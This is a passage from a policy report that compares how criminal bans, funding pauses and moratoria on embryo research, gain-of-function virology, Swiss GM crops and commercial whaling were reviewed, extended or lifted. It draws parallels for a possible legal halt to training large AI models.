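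A pardon cannot cover future offences, so nobody could use one as permission to resume training. The president also cannot pardon state crimes, so a developer convicted under a law like the Tennessee proposal would have to ask the governor for a pardon.

Companies can receive pardons too. In March 2025 Trump pardoned the company that runs the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, along with its founders. But in *Knote v. United States* (1877) the Supreme Court held that a pardon does not entitle the former owner of confiscated property to the money from its sale once that money has reached the Treasury. An AI company whose assets the government had already seized and sold would probably need Congress to compensate it.

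## Criminal bans on embryo research and cloning in Germany, Britain and Australia

Germany, Britain and Australia made parts of human embryo research a crime between 1990 and 2002, so their legislators have had decades to reconsider the bans. Scientists use embryos a few days old to study infertility and miscarriage, and to obtain stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. Obtaining the cells normally destroys the embryo, and many opponents regard this as killing a human being.

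British and Australian legislators have since legalised several things their original laws forbade, while German legislators have changed much less. One explanation is the way the laws were written. Britain paired its offences with licences and let ministers widen what a licence could cover. Australia required an independent review of its ban after three years. Germany's law had neither feature.

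### Germany: offences without research licences

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed *The Embryo Protection Act* in 1990. Under the original text, anyone who tries to fertilise an egg for a purpose other than making the woman it came from pregnant faces up to three years in prison or a fine. The law also forbids using an embryo for any purpose that does not serve its survival, so researchers cannot use embryos left over from fertility treatment. Cloning an embryo carries up to five years in prison, and attempting it is also an offence, according to lexmea's *Embryonenschutzgesetz*, an online edition of the current law.

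No German agency can license an exception for research. A scientist with a promising project would have to persuade the Bundestag to change the law, or go ahead and hope that a court would interpret it in the scientist's favor.

In 2005 and 2006 a fertility doctor in Berlin tested embryos for three couples who were likely to pass on serious genetic defects, then reported himself to prosecutors. On 6 July 2010 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, upheld his acquittal. It held that he had still been trying to bring about a pregnancy, and that the cells he had removed for testing could not have developed into embryos. The ruling settled what doctors could do under the Embryo Protection Act without changing its text. Few AI developers would want to clarify a law by risking 20 years in prison, the penalty the Sanders and Casar bill would impose.

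The Bundestag responded to the ruling on 7 July 2011, when members voted without party instructions on three cross-party drafts and passed the most permissive one by 326 votes to 260. The resulting law, which the Federal Law Gazette's *The Embryo Protection Act* dates to 21 November 2011, made embryo testing an offence except where parents faced a high risk of passing on a serious hereditary disease, or of a miscarriage or stillbirth. An ethics committee had to approve each case. The government's detailed regulations took effect only in February 2014. Legislators therefore did not relax the ban beyond what the court had already allowed, and they added new conditions.

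Doctors have also found other ways to work within the Act. *Wandel in der Implementation des Deutschen Embryonenschutzgesetzes*, an article on how practice under the law has changed, argues that many doctors and courts read it liberally, and that German patients therefore get treatment of an internationally comparable standard, except for egg donation, which is banned. Researchers have not gained similar freedom. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, called in 2021 for the law to allow research on leftover embryos, but the main research offences do not appear to have changed since 1990.

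Germany did relax a related law, the Bundestag's *Stem Cell Act* (2002). The 1990 Act stopped scientists from making embryonic stem cells in Germany, but not from importing them. The Stem Cell Act banned imports "as a matter of principle" and set conditions for permits. Laboratories could import only cells that existed before 1 January 2002, so that German demand could not lead anyone abroad to destroy an embryo.

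A fixed cut-off date makes a ban stricter over time unless legislators move it, because old cell cultures accumulate mutations and German researchers cannot use newer ones. On 11 April 2008 the Bundestag voted 346 to 228 to move the date to 1 May 2007, according to *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany* by DRZE, a German bioethics reference centre. Researchers gained access to cells from another five years and four months, and supporters of the ban kept the principle that German demand should not cause the destruction of embryos. The date doesn't appear to have moved since.

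### Britain: offences with licences

Britain's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* set up a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and made it a crime to create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for unlicensed work that the HFEA could have licensed, and ten years for work that no licence can authorise, such as keeping an embryo for more than 14 days.

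A research licence covers one project for at most three years, and the HFEA may grant it only if the project needs to use embryos. As enacted, the Act barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the HFEA and limited them to fewer than half of its ordinary members.

The 1990 Act allowed research for five purposes, including treating infertility and understanding miscarriage. It also let ministers add purposes by regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. Members can accept or reject regulations but normally cannot amend them, so a government can seek one narrow change without reopening the whole subject.

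Ministers used this power in 2001. An expert group under the government's chief medical officer had recommended wider research in August 2000, according to DRZE's *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001*. The Commons approved the change by 366 votes to 174 on 19 December, and the Lords followed on 22 January. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001* took effect on 31 January, less than six months after the expert report, and let the HFEA license research into serious disease in general. Lord Hunt, who had taken them through the Lords, later gave Parkinson's, Alzheimer's, cancer and diabetes as examples, according to Hansard's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015 Debate* (2015). New purposes had to concern knowledge about embryos or disease, so a minister could not have used the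 power to permit embryo research for testing cosmetics.

The second relaxation concerned treatment. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. If that DNA is faulty, doctors can combine the mother's main genetic material with a donor egg that has healthy mitochondria, so the child has DNA from three people. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* allowed doctors to place only "permitted" embryos in a woman, but it let ministers extend that term to embryos made with donated mitochondria.

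The Commons approved regulations permitting mitochondrial donation by 382 votes to 128 on 3 February 2015, according to the UK Parliament's *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation* (2015). MPs had a free vote, although both main parties' front benches supported the change, according to The Irish Times' *British MPs vote in favour of ‘three-person embryo’ law*. In the Lords, Lord Deben moved to refuse approval until a joint committee had reported on matters including safety. He lost by 280 votes to 48, according to the UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015).

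Delivering the treatment took longer than legalising it. The HFEA licensed the first clinic in March 2017, and doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in July 2025, more than ten years after the votes.

Britain's 1990 Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but cloning involves no fertilisation. In November 2001 the High Court held that cloned embryos fell outside the Act. Within three weeks Parliament had made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, and higher courts later rejected the High Court's reading. A law that defined a prohibited AI system by today's training methods could leave a similar gap, and developers could then resume the work by another method while the ban was still in force.

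### Why the 14-day limit needs an Act of Parliament

The 14-day limit is in section 3 of the 1990 Act, in the list of things a licence cannot authorise. It falls earlier if the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the beginning of the body's head-to-tail axis, appears first. Ministers can add research purposes, but they cannot use that power to change the limit. Section 3 also lets them prohibit further ways of keeping or using embryos by regulations, so they can tighten the rules but cannot lengthen the 14 days. Even changing the day on which the count starts, so that the rule would fit embryos created without mixing egg and sperm, required Parliament to pass the 2008 Act.

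For decades the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, suggests that it may have been only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". In 2016 two research teams grew embryos to 12 or 13 days, and calls to extend the limit increased. The limit's long survival before then is therefore weak evidence that such rules are hard to change. A ban on superintelligence could survive for years for the same reason, until a developer was able to build it.

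In November 2024 the HFEA backed extending the limit on embryo research from 14 to 28 days, with scientists applying case by case, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, recommended a new maximum of 30 days after a review that included a public dialogue. This would let scientists study the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. For each project beyond 14 days, they would have to justify a time limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence.

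Smajdor objects that the public heard about the benefits from the scientists who stand to gain. She says scientists once promised that embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases, claims that now look exaggerated. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, replies in effect that scientists cannot study conditions that arise after day 14 without studying embryos older than that. Both can be right, since the research may require extending the 14-day limit and its results may still disappoint.

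Parliament may take a long time to act on the recommendation. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, recorded in Hansard, Baroness Blake, speaking for the government, said it had no time to reform the Act in the current session. Baroness Deech, who once chaired the HFEA, asked for a committee and a draft bill, and accepted that the work "might well take some years".

Deech also suggested letting ministers extend the 14-day limit by regulations. That would make this extension and later ones easier, but it could weaken public confidence in the limit. Some legislators may have accepted licensed research in 1990 partly because the Act set a limit that neither the regulator nor a minister could move. The Nuffield Council wants to keep a clear limit in law, and participants in its public dialogue asked for one.

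### Australia: a ban with a compulsory review

Australia's prime minister and state leaders agreed in April 2002 to ban human cloning and to allow research only on embryos left over from fertility treatment. Parliament passed two Acts that year that required a licence for this research and made creating a cloned embryo punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The ban covered all human cloning, including therapeutic cloning, in which scientists replace an egg's nucleus with one from a patient's cell and try to obtain stem cells that the patient's body is less likely to reject.

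Both Acts required an independent review three years after they became law, as *Regulating stem cell research and human cloning in an Australian context* (2008) explains. The government appointed a committee under John Lockhart, a former judge, in June 2005. The committee received 1,035 submissions and reported that December with 54 recommendations. It recommended keeping the ban on reproductive cloning but licensing the creation of cloned embryos for research, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Lockhart Review Recommendations*.

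The federal cabinet was not inclined to act on the findings, according to a speech in ACT Hansard (2008), the record of the Canberra region's legislature. Kay Patterson, a senator and former health minister, put forward her own bill instead. JURIST's *Australia PM allows parliamentary free vote on stem cell cloning ban* (2006) reported that Prime Minister John Howard agreed to a free vote.

The bill passed the Senate in November 2006 by 34 votes to 32, and the House of Representatives on 6 December by 82 to 62. According to Echo Education, Howard, his two deputies and Labor's leader, Kevin Rudd, all opposed it. If one senator who supported the bill had voted against it, it would have failed, because the vote would have been 33 to 33 and a tied vote fails in the Australian Senate.

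The result was an amending Act, the Parliament of Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction* (2006), which took effect in June 2007. It separates practices that are "completely prohibited" from those "prohibited unless authorised by a licence". The first group includes placing a cloned embryo in a woman and growing any embryo outside the body for more than 14 days, both punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Creating a cloned embryo for research moved to the second group, so scientists with a licence may do it, but doing it without one remains a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

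The 2006 Act also ordered another review, in which the reviewers had to recommend amendments after considering, among other things, what research or clinical practice the law had prevented. The European Commission's reviews of the AI Act's prohibitions include no comparable question. The Australian reviewers also had to consider community standards and could recommend narrower licences, so the requirement did not favour relaxation outright.

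A duty to review still depends on someone appointing the reviewers. The 2006 Act required a report before 12 December 2010, but the minister did not announce the committee until 21 December, and it reported the following May. The government faced no penalty, and it is hard to see what penalty a legislature could have imposed.

By then the law allowed cloning research, but scientists had little reason to do more of it. In 2007 they had learned to turn adult human cells into cells resembling embryonic stem cells, without using an embryo. The Legislation Review Committee's *Report of the Independent Review* (2011) recommended that cloning research be allowed to continue under the existing controls, though the five reviewers disagreed about whether it should. It said even supporters of embryonic stem cell research accepted that progress with cloned cells had not matched "the hope (and hype)".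 The public may have lost interest too, as the committee received only 264 submissions, fewer than before.

### Did the design of the law make the difference?

The laws now treat the same activities as follows:

| Activity | Germany | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on embryos left over from fertility treatment | Crime, no licence available | Legal with a licence | Legal with a licence |
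| Creating cloned embryos for research | Crime, no licence available | Legal with a licence | Legal with a licence |
| Treatment with donated mitochondria | Probably a crime | Legal with a licence since 2015 | Legal with a licence since 2022 |
| Growing an embryo for research beyond 14 days | Crime, no licence available | Crime, no licence available | Crime, no licence available |
| Placing a cloned embryo in a woman | Crime | Crime | Crime |

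Australia is good evidence that a compulsory review can change the outcome. The cabinet had little wish to reopen the subject, and under an ordinary ban it could have avoided doing so. The review put a detailed proposal before Parliament at a fixed time, and Patterson's bill followed from it. But the bill also needed a sponsor, a free vote and enough votes in the Senate. With a slightly different Senate, the same review requirement would have produced a report but no change in the law.

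Britain's power to allow mitochondrial donation by regulations seems mainly to have saved time. Australian law made it a crime to create an embryo by fertilisation with genetic material from more than two people, and no minister could lift that ban by regulations. Australia therefore had to pass another Act to allow the procedure, seven years after Britain. Some of that delay may have come from waiting to see the results in Britain.

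Comparing decisions within Britain removes much of the influence of national culture. Parliament approved new research purposes within six months of an expert report, but has not changed the 14-day limit in the two years since the HFEA backed an extension. This is consistent with the view that the choice of legal instrument affects how easily a rule can be changed. However, the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because extending the limit is more controversial than adding a purpose, and legislators probably put the limit in the Act itself for that reason.

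German history is the most obvious rival explanation. Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners and took part in mass killing, and the 1949 constitution opens by declaring human dignity inviolable, a principle that not even a constitutional amendment may abolish. The Constitutional Court has held that the state must protect unborn life, but it has not decided how far this applies to an embryo in a laboratory. A German legislator might therefore oppose embryo research, or doubt that the constitution allows it, regardless of the law's provisions on licences and reviews.

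History may also explain why Germany chose a strict law, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. But the Act's form had a more technical cause. In 1990 the federal parliament had power over criminal law but no general power to regulate reproductive medicine, so a federal embryo law had to consist largely of offences. A constitutional amendment gave the federal parliament the wider power in 1994. It has not replaced the research offences with a licensing system in the more than 30 years since, which suggests that the lack of licences is at most part of the explanation.

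The Stem Cell Act complicates the historical explanation, because the same parliament, with the same history, relaxed it within six years. That law had permits and an established group of users who could show how the old cut-off date hindered them. It was also easier to relax because the embryos had already been destroyed abroad. Even with permits, the Bundestag had to pass a statute to change the date.

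Religious affiliation alone does not explain why Australia legalised cloning for research while Germany kept its ban. About 64% of people in Australia's 2006 census described themselves as Christian, and about 61% in Germany's 2011 census belonged to the Catholic or main Protestant churches. These figures don't measure how strongly legislators felt, however, and religion may have had more influence in Germany, where the largest party is Christian Democratic by name and tradition.

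All three countries used free votes for their main relaxations, so party discipline cannot explain the difference between them. But the Australian bill would almost certainly have failed if Howard and Rudd had instructed their members to vote against it.

Germany's ban may also have lasted because it left few people with a direct interest in ending it. Licensed scientists in Britain learn where the limit hinders their work, publish results and can ask the HFEA to allow more. German scientists who want to study human embryos have to work abroad or choose another subject, which leaves fewer specialists in the country to argue for reform. A complete ban on training large AI models could have a similar effect if it lasted long enough for researchers to leave the field, although AI companies would start with far more money and influence than embryologists had in 1990.

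Three countries are too few to separate these causes, especially since each legislature designed its own law. France gives the explanation some further support. Its 1994 law banned embryo research and required Parliament to re-examine the subject within five years. Parliament did so five years late, in 2004, when it let an agency authorise some projects for a trial period. In 2013 it replaced the ban with a permanent licensing system. France also had a large Catholic population and a strong tradition of protecting human dignity in law, so neither is enough to keep a ban in place.

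## Pauses in US research funding: gain-of-function viruses and stem cells

The US federal government has restricted embryo research mostly by refusing to fund it, which leaves scientists free to do the work with other money, whereas Germany, Britain and Australia made parts of it a crime. The US government has also withheld funding from experiments that might make viruses more dangerous. Officials later lifted restrictions in both fields, so they can help show whether research resumes after a halt.

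### The first gain-of-function pause

The gain-of-function research that concerns regulators consists of experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Biologists say they may need such experiments to learn which genetic changes could start a pandemic, according to WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse*. The dispute over this work intensified in 2011, when it emerged that Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, leading flu researchers voluntarily agreed to stop this work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

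On 17 October 2014, after a series of safety incidents at its own laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful in mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. Instrument Business Outlook reported that the government only encouraged scientists to pause work that already had federal money or had never needed it.

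The gain-of-function pause had no set end date and would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy on the research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish the policy in 2015. They finished it in December 2017.

Some projects restarted much sooner, because the head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, said the pause had initially stopped 21 projects. NIH exempted ten of them over the next three years, five on influenza and five on MERS. MERS researchers, for instance, wanted to adapt the virus to mice so they could test drugs and vaccines.

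Meanwhile, a federal biosecurity advisory board weighed the risks and benefits and concluded in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function projects needed extra oversight. The White House published guidance on how to review those projects in January 2017, and the health department took another 11 months to turn it into a framework. NIH's short *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, the day the framework came out.

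The framework required an independent panel to assess a proposal's safety, benefits, risks and ethics before the department considered it, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017). Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that Collins said this was no significant shift, since NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who had long opposed the work, still doubted that its benefits exceeded its potential harm.

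CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some scientists planned to resume their experiments as soon as the pause ended. The two best-known teams, Kawaoka's and Fouchier's, had to wait for the new review. They passed it in 2018 and were ready to restart in early 2019, more than four years after the pause began. By early 2023 the department had put only three proposals through the review. Perhaps few scientists still wanted to do such work, or perhaps, as critics of the research suspected, officials defined it so narrowly that most projects escaped review.

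### The restriction returns

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In a notice the following month, quoted by the University of Maine, NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern and in foreign countries with inadequate oversight. NIH suspended support for all other such projects at least until the government put a new policy into effect.

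The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise the rules, according to *Trump executive order halts funding for high risk pathogen research* (2025). The resulting document, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

The new policy goes much further than the 2014 pause. It covers all pathogens instead of three kinds of virus, and it permanently bars federal money for research with any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. A new independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding and be barred from life-science grants for up to five years. Purely computational work, including software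 that designs new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign country or entity of concern.

In both 2014 and 2025, the government said it would end the suspension once it had a new policy. The 2017 policy let scientists apply for funding again, while the 2026 policy permanently bars it. A condition like this determines when a pause ends, but officials can still decide later what to allow afterward.

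By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the second suspension was ending. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised to lift it as soon as agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body. The policy's deadlines for these steps fell in mid-October and mid-November, although its introduction gives agencies until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance. Even after that, scientists whose projects NIH has flagged will have to go through the new process before they can resume.

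Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd disease to make up about half of a list meant to prevent catastrophic outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had called the 2014 pause "really excellent news", told reporters that the new policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology would rather the government paid for safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

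### The limit on stem cell funding

James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, with money from the biotechnology company Geron. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. The Clinton administration decided that NIH could still fund work on cells that others had extracted, and invited applications, but George W. Bush took office before NIH had awarded any grants.

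On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing stem cell lines, but not on new ones. (A line is a culture of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory.) This was less than most scientists had hoped, but it led to the first federal grants in the field. Scientists could still use private, state or local money to work on newer lines.

A scientist with both kinds of funding had to keep them apart, which could mean a second laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in California, said he was limiting his effort "in this field" because it took time and resources away from other work. Most of the approved lines were also unsuitable for treating patients, because laboratories had grown them on mouse cells.

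Congress voted to loosen the limit in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both bills. Barack Obama removed the limit by executive order on 9 March 2009, seven weeks after becoming president. NIH approved the first newer stem cell lines that December, after writing ethical guidelines.

In August 2010 a federal judge halted the new funding that Obama had allowed, ruling that it probably violated the Dickey-Wicker Amendment. An appeals court suspended the order about two weeks later and overturned it the following April, but for a while scientists did not know whether they would keep their grants.

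### How far American research fell, and who recovered

The best evidence on the effect of the 2001 limit comes from Furman, Murray and Stern's *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They took 16 important articles on human embryonic stem cells that NIH had listed in a report just before Bush's decision, and counted later papers citing those articles as a measure of follow-on research. They counted papers by American scientists separately from papers by scientists elsewhere.

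A falling American share would not prove that the limit caused the fall, since other countries were investing more in science generally. The study therefore used a comparison group of 51 articles on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also took off in 1998 from American work, and Bush's policy did not affect it. The method, called difference-in-differences, asks how much more the American position weakened in stem cells than in RNA interference:

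effect = (change in US output relative to foreign output, stem cells) ÷ (the same change, RNA interference)

For 2002 and 2003, there were about 41 American papers for every 100 the comparison predicted. This is a result of about 0.41, where 1 would mean no effect.

| Period | US follow-on research compared with the predicted level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

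By 2007 the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. American research had largely caught up two years before Obama lifted the limit.

Scientists at the 25 leading American research universities drove much of the recovery. Their output fell by about a third on average and returned almost to the predicted level after 2003, while output at other American institutions fell by 46% and recovered only partly. Leading universities could raise private money. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Americans' output of papers with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

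State governments probably contributed little at first. California and several other states promised money, but none funded research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005, after the recovery had begun. Federal money may have helped more than one would expect given the restrictions. NIH spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005 and $88 million in 2008, all under Bush's rules.

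The limit itself probably doesn't explain the 2001 figure. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers that appeared in 2001 came from work that began before August. They attribute the early drop to scientists' uncertainty after the 2000 election about whether the new president would fund them at all. The later figures are better evidence of the limit's effect, although they rest on only 16 starting articles. When the study used other kinds of stem cell research as the comparison, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. That comparison may understate the effect, since scientists could move from one kind of stem cell to another.

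The study is also weak evidence about how work resumes, because it measures how scientists adapted while the limit was in force, and its data stop before the limit ended. American output did not rise above the predicted level, as it might have if a halt led to faster progress later.

### Why funding pauses are easy to lift

NIH lifted the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding by issuing a notice, and President Obama lifted the limit on stem cell funding by executive order. Neither step required a vote in Congress, whereas repealing a criminal ban would. Because the restrictions had created no criminal offences, nobody was awaiting trial or in prison for violating them when they ended.

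Another reason researchers could resume more easily was that the restrictions had never stopped the whole field. Exempted virus projects continued, and Thomson kept working with Geron's money, so some laboratories were still running when federal funding returned.

That same gap makes a funding restriction a weak way to prevent dangerous work. The 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require further legislation. For now, institutions that receive federal life-science money must report such research even when someone else pays for it. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight, and warns that refusing may hurt their chances of federal funding later. A foreign laboratory that wants no American money can ignore the policy.

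Congress can make a funding restriction much more durable. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment is part of an annual spending law, so it expires unless Congress renews it each year. Congress has done so since 1996, including when Democrats controlled both houses and the presidency. Legislators vote on it as one paragraph of a spending bill, and few would risk blocking the whole bill to remove it.

### What carries over to AI training

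The largest AI developers train models with money from investors and customers, so they could carry on if the US government stopped paying for AI training. University and national laboratories would have to stop some projects. To halt training at the companies, the government would need a law or order that covered private activity.

American stem cell research had recovered by 2007, mainly because scientists could find other funding. Harvard's scientists, for example, could accept donations because the work remained legal. A company could not get around a ban on training large models by finding another investor, so the stem cell recovery is no reason to expect AI training to recover while a ban is in force.

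AI companies might still be able to work abroad, though it would be harder for them than it was for biologists. An American biologist could write a paper with a colleague in Israel, where the government supported the research. An AI company would need a large data centre in a country without the ban, and its own government could restrict chip exports or forbid its citizens to take part. Smaller companies would find this harder than large ones, much as less wealthy universities struggled to replace federal money after 2001.

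The effect of uncertainty probably does carry over to AI. American stem cell output fell behind before Bush announced his policy, and AI investors might likewise delay a long training project while Congress debated a ban. Uncertainty can also outlast a restriction. Virologists faced a second funding pause less than eight years after the first ended.

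## Temporary moratoria that lasted: Swiss genetically modified crops and commercial whaling

The 2014 pause in gain-of-function funding lasted two years longer than officials expected. Two other restrictions that began as temporary have lasted for decades. In 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified (GM) crops, and it now runs until the end of 2030. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling and promised to reconsider by 1990, but the suspension is still in force.

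The Swiss moratorium expires unless Parliament renews it, while the whaling limit stays in force until the Commission's members change it.

### Switzerland: five years, renewed five times

On 27 November 2005, 55.6% of Swiss voters supported the moratorium, according to Times Higher Education (2005). A coalition of environmental, consumer and farming groups had proposed it as a popular initiative, which passes only with a majority of both voters and cantons, the Swiss states. The vote added the moratorium to the constitution, with an end date in November 2010.

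The Swiss moratorium bans only the commercial cultivation of GM crops. It exempts field trials and the sale of GM products as food or animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. The federal agricultural research institute has run a fenced trial site near Zurich since 2014, so Swiss scientists have kept some practical experience of growing these plants.

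Parliament has extended the moratorium five times, for a different main reason each time:

- In 2010, to November 2013. The government wanted a national research programme on GM crops to finish "without political pressure", according to the Swiss government's *Extension of moratorium “For GMO-free agriculture”*.
- In 2013, to November 2017. A later report by the Swiss government gives continuing opposition to the crops as the reason.
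- In 2017, to the end of 2021. The government still had doubts about coexistence, meaning whether farmers could grow GM and other crops near each other without mixing them, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*.
- In 2022, to the end of 2025. The Swiss Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, wanted time to work out how the law should treat new breeding techniques.
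- In 2025, to the end of 2030. A separate law on those techniques was not ready, and the government wanted to avoid a legal vacuum, Swissinfo reported.

The first extension also made the later ones easier because Parliament moved the moratorium from the constitution into the Gene Technology Act, as the Swiss Federal Council (2009) had proposed. Extending it in the constitution would have required another national vote. Parliament can extend a statute by simple majority, and opponents can force a popular vote only if they collect 50,000 signatures.

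### What the research programme found

From 2007 to 2011, scientists in the national research programme NFP 59 studied the benefits and risks of releasing GM plants. They found no environmental risks specific to genetic engineering in agriculture. Parliament knew this when it extended the moratorium in 2013.

The first extension gave the scientists time to finish, but their finding had no legal effect. Nobody had made it a condition for ending the moratorium, and the law did not require Parliament to act on it.

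Environmental risk was only one reason people supported the moratorium. According to the Swiss government's *GMO-free agriculture*, all the cantons, the farmers' organisations, and consumer and environmental groups supported the first extension when the government consulted on it, while researchers and some business organisations opposed it. Many Swiss food labels guarantee that products are GM-free, and farmers use the guarantee to sell them. A study showing that GM maize does not harm insects would not remove farmers' commercial interest in the moratorium.

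Farmers also had little to gain from the crops. Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei (2025), an alliance that campaigns for GM-free farming, argues that technical difficulties, more than regulation, explain why there are no GM varieties of interest to Swiss farmers. The alliance has a stake in that view, but the government also saw little demand. In 2016 it said it would prepare a legal framework for GM crops if consumers became more willing to accept them and farmers showed real interest. It also proposed confining cultivation to particular areas. Parliament rejected that plan and extended the moratorium.

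By then, the government's condition for ending the moratorium was quite different from what a reader might have expected in 2008. Supporters of a halt to AI training who promise to end it once researchers find a safe method could also change their condition, for example by asking next whether the public accepts the technology or whether workers benefit.

### The dispute over new breeding techniques

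The Swiss moratorium covers crops made with gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which let breeders change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. The Swiss government hopes these tools could produce crops that need less pesticide or tolerate drought better.

When Parliament extended the moratorium in March 2022, it ordered the government to submit draft rules by mid-2024 for approving such plants according to their risk. The deadline is in the Swiss Parliament's amended Act, *Bundesgesetz über die Gentechnik im Ausserhumanbereich* (2022). The government missed the deadline. By October 2024 it was planning to present a bill in the first quarter of 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years* (2024).

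A parliamentary committee therefore proposed a two-year extension, to the end of 2027, but the government asked for five years. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reported that the National Council, the lower house, approved the five-year extension by 153 votes to 42. The upper house followed in June 2025 without a vote against, according to Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the Moratorium on Genetic Engineering* (2025).

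Neither side is satisfied. The business federation economiesuisse accuses the government of dragging out the new rules and calls the continued ban a bad sign for innovation in Switzerland. Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei fears that the special law will undermine the moratorium well before 2030. In its response to the draft, it argued that the existing Gene Technology Act is already a modern law on risk and that gene editing should stay under it. Swissinfo reports that campaigners have also launched a popular initiative, the Food Protection Initiative, against easing the rules.

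If Parliament passes the special law, farmers might be able to grow gene-edited plants while the moratorium on older GM crops continues. Opponents of a moratorium may find it easier to win such an exemption than to end the whole moratorium.

### Whaling: a limit of zero with no end date

In 1982 members of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The zero limit applies to that season "and thereafter", according to the commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*. Members also agreed in the same paragraph to keep the decision under review, based on the best scientific advice, and by 1990 "at the latest" to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider other limits.

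The *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law, 1946) requires three-quarters of the votes cast for or against for any change to the catch limits. The Commission had 89 members in 2026. If all of them voted, lifting the moratorium would take 67 votes, and 23 members could block it.

Supporters of whale protection needed the same three-quarters majority in 1982 to set the limit at zero. Since then, they have needed little more than a quarter of the votes to keep it there.

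The supermajority requirement also blocks stricter protection. A group of countries has sought a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the 1990s, but the proposal again fell short of the required majority in October 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Walschutzgebiet im Südatlantik scheitert erneut an Blockade* (2026).

The three-quarters rule can also stop an activity that most members want to continue, if the permission for it expires. Indigenous communities in Alaska and Russia hunt bowhead whales for food under catch limits that last a few years. At the International Whaling Commission's annual meeting in 2002, members voted 32 to 11 in favor of renewing those limits, one vote short of the three-quarters needed. Some of the 11 wanted Japan to receive a similar allowance for four coastal villages. Members agreed on a new bowhead limit by consensus that October, as the commission's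 *2002 Special Meeting* records.

### How the promised review lost its force

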